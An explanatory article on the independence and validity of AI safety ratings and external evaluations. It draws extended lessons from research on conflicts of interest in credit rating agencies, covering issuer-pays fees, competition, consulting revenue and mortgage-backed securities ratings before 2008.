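# Independence and validity of commercial AI safety ratings

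## What a safety rating is, and what independence and validity mean

An AI safety rating is a published judgement by an outside body of how safe an AI model or its developer is, given as a grade, a score or a place in a ranking. Both companies and nonprofit organisations issue these ratings. Older examples of raters include credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default, and cyber risk firms, which score companies by how exposed their networks look from outside. The company, bond or model being rated is called the rated party. Readers can rarely repeat the rater's work, so they need to ask whether the rater is free to publish what it finds (independence) and whether the score measures or predicts harm (validity).

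European financial law has a definition of a rating that also works well for AI safety. *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) covers ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) record. It defines a rating as any opinion or score based on an established methodology and a defined ranking system of categories, whatever the publisher calls it. An analyst helps form an opinion, while a score comes from a statistical or algorithmic model alone. Either still counts as a rating if the rated party did not ask for it, and is then called unsolicited. *Defined ranking system* (2026), a short answer from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which supervises ESG raters, describes a rating as the provider's "value judgement", set in two or more ordered categories with a known top and bottom. A bare leaderboard fits that description poorly, because a model's position depends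 on which other models are listed and can rise when a rival is removed. Buyers and journalists still read leaderboards as ratings.

### Benchmarks, audits and certificates

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a rule for scoring the answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists one, SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, among the outside evaluations of the company's models. The result of a benchmark is a measurement, such as 40 per cent of questions correct. It becomes a rating when somebody decides that 40 per cent deserves the label "moderate risk", or combines it with five other results using weights they chose.

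An audit is an inspection with inside access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. The work combines evaluation, which measures properties of a system or a company, with verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used. For the most advanced AI, the paper calls for auditors to see model internals and governance records and to interview staff.

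Most AI safety raters rely on public information. Brundage and colleagues name three that grade developers' public safety frameworks (AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and the AI Safety Index) and found that they had disclosed only limited efforts to add non-public information. Buck, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes the work of these three as "evidence analysis" and that of bodies such as METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, as "fact generation". Buck doubts that one organisation should do both, since the skills differ so much. A rater that works from public documents can cover every developer at once without anyone's permission, but it knows only what the developers chose to disclose.

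A certificate records that its holder met a written standard, such as ISO 27001 for information security. Two companies with the same certificate may differ greatly in quality, which the certificate does not show. The European Union excludes ratings made solely for certification from its ESG rules, reasoning that they do not serve investment decisions. Certificates, audits and ratings of AI can all become outdated because developers keep changing their models after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

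### Who uses ratings

Buyers use ratings to choose between products they cannot test themselves. Brundage and colleagues expect shared outside assessments to help most where a firm or government agency lacks AI safety expertise. Insurers want ratings for pricing, and some exclude AI harms from their policies because they have so little information. Investors use ratings to compare companies, as they already do with ESG ratings. Regulators can use outside assessments as evidence of compliance. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, commit to getting external evaluations, at least where they can find qualified assessors. Journalists can use rankings to present a technical subject as a comparison short enough for a headline.

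These users need different things from the same grade. A buyer choosing between two candidates needs only to know which is safer, while an insurer needs to know how often each will fail. Buck points out that easy comparison between companies helps a rater that wants to use publicity to press them to behave better, but it also gives the companies more to lose by sharing secrets with that rater.

### Business models and the pressures they create

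Under the issuer-pays model, the rated party pays the rater. The name comes from bond issuers, whom Standard and Poor's began to charge in 1974. In AI, the leaderboard Arena takes money from companies it ranks. This model gives raters a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts that the audited companies award. OpenAI says that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the results. Brundage and colleagues also want payment not to depend on results, but they consider this rule too weak on its own, because an assessor may still expect to lose the next contract if it reports a harsh finding.

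The issuer-pays model also invites rating shopping, in which a company seeks several ratings, or ratings for several versions of a product, and publishes only the best. Chance affects every score, so the best of five scores will tend to overstate the product's safety even if all five raters are honest.

Under subscriber-pays, the users of a rating pay for it instead of the rated party. But subscribers also have a stake in the result. An investor who already holds a bond loses money when a rater downgrades it, and a firm that has built its product on one AI model doesn't want that model downgraded. Subscriber payment is also hard to combine with publishing the ratings, because once a grade is public, people can read it without paying and the rater has less to sell.

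Some raters give their ratings away to sell another product. A company that sells protective software for AI models gains customers when its free leaderboard shows that models are easy to attack. This gives it a reason to rate models harshly, especially on the faults its own product fixes. If it also rates its customers, it has a reason to let their ratings improve. The European Union addresses such conflicts among ESG raters by barring them from selling consulting or auditing from the same legal entity.

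A rater funded by philanthropy doesn't rely on customers, but it does rely on donors. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that in 2025 the nonprofit evaluator received 32 per cent of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations, and nothing from AI developers as organisations. Unrestricted donations give donors no say over a particular finding, but more than a third of the revenue came from people at two companies that Transluce might assess. Donors' influence can also work against developers, since a rater whose funders worry about AI may find it awkward to report that a danger is small. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) adds that philanthropic money is unpredictable and too scarce to support large-scale assessment.

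### The parts of independence

Most aspects of independence leave a record, although nobody can observe independence directly. *Audit Cards* (2025), a reporting template for AI evaluations, lists how the auditor was selected, conflicts of interest, compensation and level of access among the items an audit report should disclose. Six questions cover most of these aspects.

A useful measure of a rater's financial independence is the share of its income that comes from one rated party. Brundage and colleagues note that rules in other fields often treat independence as at risk when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. They suspect that AI may need a higher threshold because there are so few frontier developers to audit.

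When companies choose who rates them, raters can earn more by being known as lenient. Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would select and pay the assessors instead. Companies might contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly 10 to 50 million dollars each for the largest companies.

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* observes that an evaluator's access shapes its whole method. Access that a developer can withdraw also gives the developer leverage over the evaluator. When Anthropic pledged to embed outside evaluators such as METR, Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concluded that METR was not, partly because Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave. OpenAI made a similar pledge, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed its agreements with four assessors but objected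 that they fell short of the employee-level access its chief executive had promised. Developers lose this leverage with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

AI developers have varying degrees of control over what their assessors publish. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 require assessors to obtain written approval before they publish; the company says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that METR will publish the results of its own risk assessments, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of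 certain sensitive findings. A power to remove secrets is much narrower than a veto, but how much narrower depends on who decides what is secret and whether the published report shows where material was removed.

Anthropic says evaluators should own no equity in the company they evaluate. Brundage and colleagues would ban direct holdings only for lead auditors and have everyone else disclose theirs, because many of the available experts have shares from past jobs at AI companies that are still private, and they cannot easily sell them. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that AI companies hold no seats on an evaluator's board and that no single funder be indispensable to the evaluator.

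A rater's independence depends partly on what else it sells. Koivula and Tlaie give the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud.

The six questions do not cover every tie. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre which hosts some of those employees. The prospect of a future job is another such tie, and is one reason Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

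### Kinds of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the thing it is named after. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives two examples of how it can fail. Questions about pathogens may test general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, and hacking exercises may test puzzle-solving rather than the ability to attack a real network.

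Ratings of companies can fail in the same way. According to Buck, AI Lab Watch at first marked Google down on security because Google disclosed little about it, and some Google DeepMind staff found the rating less credible as a result. If a rater penalises companies for not disclosing, its security score partly measures disclosure, but if it uses a best guess instead, companies with unusually poor security benefit from staying silent.

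Convergent validity is agreement between different raters that claim to measure the same thing. Agreement is weak evidence of validity when the raters all read the same company documents, because they can all make the same mistake. Wide disagreement is more informative, because it means either that some raters are wrong or that they mean different things by "safety". For example, one may mean resistance to misuse and another may mean protection against theft of the model.

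Predictive validity is the degree to which a rating forecasts later outcomes, such as defaults, breaches or harmful incidents. Its two components are rank ordering (whether worse-rated parties fail more often than better-rated ones) and calibration (whether parties at each grade fail as often as the grade implies). In the invented table below, a rater has given each of four grades to 100 models and stated how many models in each grade it expects to fail within a year. The last three columns show three possible results.

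| Grade | Failures the grade implies | Ordered and calibrated | Ordered, badly calibrated | Right total, no order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| D | 12 | 12 | 48 | 5 |
| All 400 models | 20 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

A buyer choosing between an A and a D could use the badly calibrated rater's grades, because they rank the models correctly. An insurer would be misled, because on a policy that pays $1 million per failure, the A grade implies an expected cost of $10,000 when the true expected cost is $40,000. If a rater gets the total number of failures right but its grades don't rank the models by risk, an insurer covering all 400 models would collect about enough in premiums, but a buyer would learn nothing from the grades. Many ratings state no failure rate, so only their order can be tested.

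The base rate is how often the outcome occurs in the whole rated population, which is 5 per cent in the two columns that total 20 failures. Even with the ordered and calibrated rater, 88 of the 100 models graded D got through the year without failing, so one D-rated model with a clean record does not show that the rater was wrong. Low base rates also make predictive validity slow to establish. Suppose that 20 developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic failure each year. The chance that none of them fails is about 82 per cent over one year and 37 per cent over five. Until one fails, a rater that gave every developer top marks would look faultless. Without a record of outcomes to consult, readers have to rely on construct validity and the rater's independence.

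Independence is a poor proxy for accuracy. Suppose a developer chooses a laboratory to grade its models and pays it a fixed fee. The laboratory writes its own test questions and keeps them secret, and its contract requires it to publish every result. Over several years, the models it graded poorly cause incidents five times as often as those it graded well. The grades are accurate even though the developer chose and paid the laboratory.

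Suppose a retired engineer who has no income from AI and owns no AI shares ranks developers by the number of pages in their published safety policies. No company can put pressure on this rater. But a long policy may come from a careful company or from one with a large legal department, and page count doesn't distinguish between them.

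## Credit ratings after issuers began to pay for them

Bond ratings are useful for testing whether the payer affects the grade, because agencies have rated the same bonds under different business models and enough borrowers default to show which grades were too high. A bond is a loan that investors can trade, and its issuer is the company or government that borrowed the money. On the scale used by the agencies Standard and Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, AAA is the best grade and D means default. The smallest step, such as from A to A−, is called a notch. Investors call bonds rated BBB− or higher investment grade and the rest speculative grade, or junk.

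### Why the agencies changed who pays

Before 1970 the agencies mostly sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began to charge issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. Bush writes in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* that free-riding on published ratings had reduced the industry's profits and weakened its incentives. Becker and Milbourn (2011) add in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that an agency that relies on subscriptions has to enforce limits on how subscribers share its ratings. They cite the economist White's observation that the change coincided with the spread of cheap photocopying.

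Charging issuers removed the problem, because an issuer with a good rating wants everybody to see it. Issuers were willing to pay because a rating makes a bond easier to sell, and a better rating lowers the interest that investors demand. The new arrangement also gave agencies more information, since they consider a company's non-public information only when the company is paying. In 2008 S&P charged most corporate issuers up to 4.25 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) of the amount borrowed, or up to $212,500 on a $500 million bond, with a minimum fee of $67,500.

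### The years when only Moody's charged issuers

Moody's began charging issuers before S&P did, so for a time the same bond could carry one rating paid for by its issuer and another paid for by investors. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this period to test whether issuer payment raises ratings. They compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher than S&P's while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

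The average rise was about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the bonds' interest rate by roughly 10 basis points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 dollars. These figures imply a typical bond of about $51 million.

The causal interpretation depends on the comparison with Moody's. If companies in general had become safer in 1974, or a different kind of company had started to issue bonds, both agencies would have seen the same change in the same bonds, and the gap between their grades would have stayed the same. Explaining why the gap closed requires a change at only one agency, and S&P's new source of income is the obvious candidate.

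S&P could have changed its methods or staff in the same year, and the comparison with Moody's cannot exclude this. But Jiang and colleagues also found that S&P raised its grades only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality. There is no reason to expect the effect of a general change of method to depend on the size of the fee. The result for low credit quality is more ambiguous. Issuers of weak bonds have more reason to press for a better grade because they gain most from one, but they may also have the most to tell an agency privately that is not in their published accounts.

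A higher rating can be more accurate if the earlier one was too strict. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, examined the same two switches and reached a much more favorable conclusion. After an agency adopted issuer-pays, it predicted defaults earlier and more accurately, relative to an agency that investors still paid. Its more optimistic ratings also predicted higher profits at the rated companies. Bonsall argues that a contract between issuer and agency helps the agency obtain non-public information, and that the higher ratings Jiang and colleagues observed reflected what the agencies had learned.

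Both studies found that ratings rose, but they explain the rise differently. Bonsall found that the agencies became better at predicting default, whereas they should have become worse if issuers' fees had bought only leniency. Both sets of results would fit if better information raised accuracy on average while fees still bought some leniency for the largest customers, as could have happened. AI evaluators are in a similar position when the developer that pays them also gives them access to unreleased models.

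### Competition from Fitch

Moody's and S&P dominated corporate bond ratings for decades. Fitch was much smaller until new managers recapitalised it in 1989 and a series of mergers made it a serious rival. Its share of ratings in the median industry rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn found that the quality of Moody's and S&P's ratings fell as Fitch grew, although many policymakers had expected a third large agency to improve ratings.

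Becker and Milbourn's study relies on the fact that Fitch grew more in some industries than in others. In real estate, for example, Fitch's average share of ratings rose from 17 per cent in 1995–2000 to 42 per cent in 2001–2006, while in one group of transport industries it rose only from 12 to 15 per cent. They calculated these shares from about 1.1 million bond ratings, then examined how Moody's and S&P's ratings changed in the industries where Fitch gained most.

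Ratings went up as Fitch's share grew. When the share rose by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), roughly one company in five gained a notch, or one in nine after allowing for lasting differences between companies and changes in their accounts. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating. Ratings also became less informative about bond prices. The link between a bond's rating and the yield investors demanded was about a third weaker in an industry where Fitch's share was high (the 75th percentile) than in one where it was low (the 25th).

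Their most direct test of predictive validity compared S&P's company ratings with defaults within three years. The table below shows the worse-rated group's likelihood of default as a multiple of the better-rated group's.

| Fitch's share of ratings in the industry | Speculative grade compared with investment grade | B+ compared with BBB |
|---|---|---|
| Low (13 per cent) | 7.7 times | 2.4 times |
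| Median | 4.7 times | 2.1 times |
| High (31 per cent) | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |

S&P's grades still put companies in the right order where competition was strong, but they separated good risks from bad ones much less sharply. The ratios come from the simplest version of the analysis, which does not adjust for differences between industries or years. When the analysis adjusted for those differences and for a set of accounting measures, the predictive power of ratings was still almost two-thirds lower under high competition than under low competition. In the most demanding version, which also allowed the predictive power of ratings to vary by industry and year, the effect was only marginally significant. All of these estimates draw on fewer than 200 defaults, 40 of them by companies that S&P had rated investment grade three years earlier.

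Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else about those industries might have produced the pattern. Becker and Milbourn found that Fitch's share did not follow growth in borrowing or profits, so Fitch probably did not simply expand where business was booming. Accounting data predicted default equally well whether Fitch's share was high or low, so Fitch was apparently not drawn to industries that were hard to judge. They also repeated the analysis of rating levels using the share predicted from Fitch's 1995 position. Competition again raised ratings, though the size of the effect varied a good deal between versions of the analysis. These checks reduce the doubt but do not remove it, and Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, later reopened the question of whether Fitch's market share had this effect.

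Becker and Milbourn think competition made ratings worse by making a good reputation less valuable. An agency that expects large profits for decades has a lot to lose from a lenient rating that later looks wrong. When a rival takes some of those future profits, today's fee matters more by comparison. *Ratings Reform* (2014), a review of the evidence and of reform proposals, likewise concludes that more competition would probably worsen ratings inflation unless reformers first reduced the conflict of interest. Becker and Milbourn discussed their paper with S&P's Academic Council, among many other audiences, and thank its members for comments, though their findings are unfavorable to S&P.

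Rating shopping is another possible explanation, since a third agency gives issuers one more place to look for a good grade. Becker and Milbourn doubt that it mattered much here, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer could add a Fitch rating but could not avoid the other two. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (Kronlund 2019), however, found shopping in corporate bonds. Issuers often delayed a less favourable rating until after selling the bond, and bonds with upward-biased ratings were more likely to default. Investors seem to have noticed, because they demanded higher yields on those bonds.

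### Consulting fees in India

Fees are usually secret, so most studies have to infer the pressure on an agency from the size of a client or the timing of a change. Better evidence comes from India, where the securities regulator ordered rating agencies in May 2010 to disclose how much of their income from each issuer came from services other than ratings, including risk management, consulting and software.

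Baghai and Becker (2015), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, combined the disclosures with ratings from 2010 to 2015. Many Indian companies had ratings from several agencies, so they could compare different agencies' ratings of the same company in the same year. Agencies that sold the company other services rated it 0.3 notches higher on average than agencies that did not. The gap widened as revenue from those services rose. According to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, a summary of and commentary on the research, each additional standard deviation of non-rating fees added another 0.3 notches.

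An agency that advises a company might know it better, as in Bonsall's account of the 1970s. Baghai and Becker tested this with defaults. If the higher grades reflected better knowledge, companies that bought other services should have defaulted no more often than other companies with the same grade, but they defaulted more often within a year. The difference was especially clear among companies rated BB, just below investment grade. The agencies' grades were therefore badly calibrated for their consulting clients. Perhaps struggling companies are more likely to buy advice, but an accurate agency would have given those companies lower grades.

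Baghai and Becker's study is stronger evidence of harm from a conflict of interest than the study of S&P's switch, because it shows both that the grades were higher and that they were too high. The companies rated were Indian, but S&P's parent owned 67 per cent of CRISIL, the largest Indian agency, and another of the agencies studied was a Fitch subsidiary. Ratings brought in only 36 per cent of CRISIL's revenue in 2013, so the other business at stake was substantial. Baghai and Becker received funding from a research programme of India's National Stock Exchange and New York University's business school, and disclose none from a rating agency.

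The remedy is less clear. US law forbids auditors to sell many other services to the companies they audit. Money and Banking considers such a ban less necessary for credit rating agencies, because a company has only one auditor but often several raters. Investors who know which agency also sells consulting to the company can discount its rating and look at the others. That works only if the fees are public and at least one of the raters sells the company no consulting. Money and Banking also recommends making it easier for new agencies to enter the market, but Becker and Milbourn's results suggest this could lower the quality of all the ratings investors compare.

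### Moody's after its stock market listing

Pressure on a rater can also come from its owners. Moody's belonged to the business information company Dun & Bradstreet until October 2000, when it became a separate company listed on the New York Stock Exchange. Former employees later told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that the culture changed after the separation and that managers cared more about revenue and market share.

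An early draft of *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2012) tested the allegation by reversing Jiang and colleagues' comparison. It used S&P as the benchmark because S&P remained a division of the publisher McGraw-Hill throughout. Moody's was on average 0.302 notches stricter than S&P on 5,722 new corporate bonds issued from 1995 to 1999, but 0.286 notches more lenient on 2,783 new bonds issued from 2001 to 2005, a total shift of almost 0.6 notches.

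S&P's ratings showed no change in the later period, so the shift appears to have come from Moody's. It was larger for companies that issued many bonds and for companies near the top of a rating class, which could most easily benefit from being moved into the next one. Moody's also became more lenient relative to Fitch, and the shift was already visible in the first year after the listing.

Both agencies' parent companies had listed shares, so neither agency was a private partnership before or after 2000. But Moody's share price now depended much more directly on ratings, and its senior managers received shares and options in the agency itself. Kedia and colleagues, who had financial support only from their own universities, measured how high the ratings were and did not test whether they predicted default less well. Like the 1974 study, their result therefore does not show whether the ratings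 became less accurate. Moody's might have been too strict in the 1990s, in which case higher ratings could have been more accurate, but that would not obviously explain why the largest customers gained most.

### Bias when investors pay

If issuers' fees push ratings up, returning to investor payment may not fully solve the problem, because investors can exert pressure too. The best evidence on this comes from the record of Egan-Jones, a small American agency that has drawn most of its income from investors' subscriptions.

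In January 2013 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sanctioned Egan-Jones for false statements in its application for official recognition. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* reports that Egan-Jones had told the SEC it did not know whether its subscribers held particular securities or were betting against them, although its staff knew some clients' positions. At least three times, somebody passed such information to Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst.

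An analyst who knows a client's position does not necessarily act on it. To test whether this knowledge affects ratings, Tang, Peytcheva and Li, the professors who wrote the blog post, ran an experiment in which graduate business students played the analyst. Every student received the output of a rating model for two companies. Some were told that an important client of the agency would profit if the rated companies did well, and others that the client would profit if they did badly. The first group gave higher ratings. The bias shrank when students learned that a company's other investors were sophisticated. Students have no career or clients to protect, so the experiment is better evidence that such a bias can arise than of how large it is in a real agency.

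*Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* finds that Egan-Jones gave more optimistic and less accurate ratings to companies whose securities more of its clients held, and downgraded those companies later. One would expect this pattern if the agency wanted to keep its subscribers happy.

Financial regulation gives investors a second reason to want high grades. American insurers must hold capital to absorb losses, and the amount depends on the ratings of the bonds they own. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) describes rules that require $1.3 million of capital for $100 million of bonds rated BBB−, but $4.6 million if the same bonds fall one notch to BB+. An insurer would therefore like to own bonds that pay the high interest of a risky borrower but still have a high rating.

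Fazeli tested whether Egan-Jones supplied such ratings, using data from 2013 to 2015. Among bonds similar on many other measures, those with the highest yields were the most likely to get a better rating from Egan-Jones, especially near the border of investment grade. A high yield usually means the market sees more risk, which would normally lead to a worse rating. Moody's ratings did not show the same pattern. The paper is a draft and covers only two years, but it identifies a form of leniency that benefits the subscriber and works against the regulator.

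None of this makes investor-paid ratings worse overall. Earlier research that Fazeli discusses found that Egan-Jones responded to changing conditions faster than Moody's. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones with three issuer-paid agencies and found neither type consistently better. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient, with similar or lower accuracy. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often, so it had fewer sudden downgrades of several notches, but it also reversed its changes more often. Because the comparison included only one investor-paid agency, the effects of the business model are hard to separate from the firm's own habits. Still, S&P and Fitch are both issuer-paid and fell on opposite sides of Egan-Jones, so who pays does not by itself determine how good a rating will be.

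Some of the researchers who compare the two models have worked for an agency. For example, *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, by Badoer, Demiroglu and James, discloses that James was a paid expert for S&P in litigation over ratings of complex securities, and states that this had no effect on the analysis.

### Whether reputation restrains the agencies

Defenders of the issuer-pays model have long argued that no single fee is worth an agency's reputation, because investors ignore an agency they distrust and issuers will not pay for a rating that investors ignore. S&P claimed in 2007 that "reputation is more important than revenues", according to an analyst's report that Becker and Milbourn quote. Becker and Milbourn also cite work by Covitz and Harrison on ratings from 1997 to 2002, which concluded that concern for reputation had outweighed any conflict of interest at Moody's and S&P.

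Bonsall later took part in a study that supports this view. Penn State's *For credit rating agencies, reputation matters* describes the team's analysis of ratings of 537 companies from 2003 to 2015. Agencies start from financial figures and then use their discretion to make "soft adjustments". The team found that agencies did this more carefully for companies that the market considered risky, where a mistake would be more conspicuous. Ratings of the riskier companies were more accurate and more timely, and agencies were much less likely to misjudge a risky company that later went bankrupt. A Penn State professorship fund paid for part of the work.

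The study compares one group of an agency's clients with another, so it cannot show how the same agencies would have performed if investors had paid them. It also implies that agencies take less care where mistakes are harder to see. Agencies first rate many corporate bonds ten or even twenty years before repayment is due, and feedback on the safest ones is slow and rare. Reputation would restrain AI safety raters even less if the harms they rate are rarer than defaults.

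The argument also depends on customers punishing leniency, or at least not rewarding it. *Do Rating Agencies Benefit from Providing Higher Ratings?* (Beatty, Gillette and colleagues, 2019) tests this using a change made in April 2010, when Moody's and Fitch moved their ratings of American municipal bonds, which local governments issue, onto the scale they used for other debt. This raised the grades of more than half a million bonds although the risk of default had not changed. S&P did not change its grades. Using records of fees from Texas and California, Beatty and colleagues found that Moody's and Fitch subsequently earned larger fees and won market share. The two agencies had announced the change openly rather than secretly lowering their standards, but the result does show that issuers will pay more for a better grade even when it doesn't reflect a lower risk of default.

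One reason may be that regulators, as well as investors, use ratings. Thomas McGuire, then a senior executive at Moody's, argued in 1995 that issuers' fees were tolerable as long as issuers were buying credibility with investors. But American regulators had been writing ratings into their rules since 1933, when they required banks to hold extra capital against speculative-grade bonds. McGuire said that an issuer that needs a rating to satisfy such a rule is buying a licence, and an agency can go on selling licences after investors have stopped trusting its ratings.

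### Whether ending issuer payment would improve accuracy

*Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) takes McGuire's speech as a starting point. Lucas accepts that issuer payment inflates ratings but argues that ending it would not make them accurate, and supports this claim with a historical test. Sales of new bonds backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) fell from $509 billion in 2006 to almost nothing in 2008. S&P still had to keep its ratings of existing bonds up to date, but it had almost no new fees to gain by inflating them. If the hope of fees had been the only reason the ratings were too high, S&P should have corrected them at that point.

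S&P corrected its ratings of subprime bonds slowly. In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS predicted that 292 of 400 widely followed subprime bonds would lose at least part of their principal. S&P had downgraded many of the 292, but it still rated 96 of them investment grade, including 24 at AAA. In July, the UBS analysts named 257 bonds that they expected to lose everything, 39 of which S&P rated investment grade. All 257 did lose everything. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to judge these bonds, and believes the agency had lost the ability to be accurate over decades when it didn't need to be accurate to make money.

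Lucas is an interested party. As an analyst at UBS until 2008, Lucas took part in the research that produced the forecasts used as the standard of comparison. Lucas also worked for Moody's, S&P's main competitor, early on and again from 2008 to 2018. However, the outcomes supported the UBS forecasts, and market prices at the time implied a similarly poor outlook.

A more serious problem is that the test removed only one incentive. S&P still earned most of its money from issuers in other markets. Lucas replies that the banks arranging subprime bonds had already given up on those bonds, and that companies buying ordinary corporate ratings did not care how S&P graded mortgages. But each downgrade was an admission that an earlier rating had been wrong, and an agency may resist such admissions for reasons unrelated to fees. Two years without new business also cannot show how an agency would perform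 if investors had always paid it, because by Lucas's own account issuer payment had ruined the skills.

The test does support a narrower point about reform. Some critics would assign agencies to bonds at random and pay them a fixed fee, which resembles the common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose for AI assessments. Lucas expects agencies with a guaranteed income to cut costs instead of improving their analysis, unless good work brings them more business. Lucas would instead cap what an agency earns from issuers for ratings at what it earns from investors for research. Issuer revenue is currently about twenty times as large, so the agencies would have to produce far more research that investors want to buy. They would also depend more on subscribers who, like Egan-Jones's clients, already own the bonds.

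## Mortgage ratings before 2008 and the rules that followed

The pressures described so far moved corporate bond ratings by less than one notch on average. Ratings of mortgage-backed securities, which are built from home loans, were wrong by far more. Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of these securities between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report of the official US inquiry, the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

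### How pooled mortgages became AAA bonds

To make a mortgage-backed security, a bank sets up a legal entity that buys a large pool of home loans and pays for them by selling bonds in layers called tranches. Borrowers' payments go first to the owners of the top tranche, then to those of the next one down, so the bottom tranche takes losses first. The top tranche can be much safer than the average loan in the pool if the tranches below it are large enough to absorb the losses.

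The rating agencies decided how much loss the lower tranches had to absorb before the top tranche could be rated AAA. MacKenzie (2011), in *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, reconstructed their methods from documents and 87 interviews. S&P required an AAA tranche to survive defaults on the scale of the Great Depression. If 10 per cent of ordinary loans would default in such a slump, its analysts might assume 40 per cent for a pool of subprime loans with small deposits and little paperwork. If that pool is worth $1 billion and the lender recovers half of each defaulted loan, the loss is $200 million, so the top $800 million could be rated AAA. About four-fifths of a typical subprime security was rated AAA, and spare interest payments gave it some further protection.

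Some evidence supported these ratings. In 2000 a mild recession doubled the share of subprime borrowers behind on their payments within six months, yet most investors lost nothing, even in tranches rated BBB. But house prices kept rising throughout the recession, so borrowers in trouble could sell, and lenders lost less when they foreclosed. Nobody had seen how subprime securities would perform if prices fell across the whole country.

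Buyers of BBB tranches had money at risk much sooner than buyers of AAA tranches, so they often looked at the individual loans, which AAA buyers almost never did. Some built their own default models, asked for the loan records and refused to buy until the bank replaced loans they disliked. Many deals could not go ahead without BBB buyers, so these buyers acted as a private check on lending.

Banks then found a less demanding buyer in the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), a pool of bonds or loans that is itself divided into tranches. Early CDOs held corporate debt, but in 1999 banks began to fill them with tranches of mortgage securities. A CDO that held mainly BBB tranches could still sell most of its own bonds as AAA. Sales of CDOs backed by mortgages and other consumer debt rose from just over $20 billion in 2001 to $307.7 billion in 2006.

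### The assumption about correlation

Making AAA bonds out of BBB bonds is reasonable if the BBB bonds tend to fail for separate reasons, since it is then very unlikely that most of them will fail together. If they all fail for the same reason, pooling them achieves little. The agencies expressed this tendency to fail together as a correlation between 0 and 1. In the simplest version of the model they used, which the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek developed for large pools of similar loans, the chance that more than half the pool defaults is

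Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ )

where p is each bond's own chance of default, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (the area under a bell curve to the left of a given point). For bonds that each have a 5 per cent chance of default, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation | Chance that more than half the bonds default |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.13 per cent |
| 0.5 | 1.0 per cent |
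| 0.8 | 3.3 per cent |

A tranche that loses money only when more than half the bonds default is about 25 times as likely to fail at a correlation of 0.8 as at 0.3. S&P assumed 0.3 for securities backed by the same type of loan, and Moody's used a similar figure. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that at a correlation of 0.5, building CDOs from BBB mortgage tranches would not have been worthwhile.

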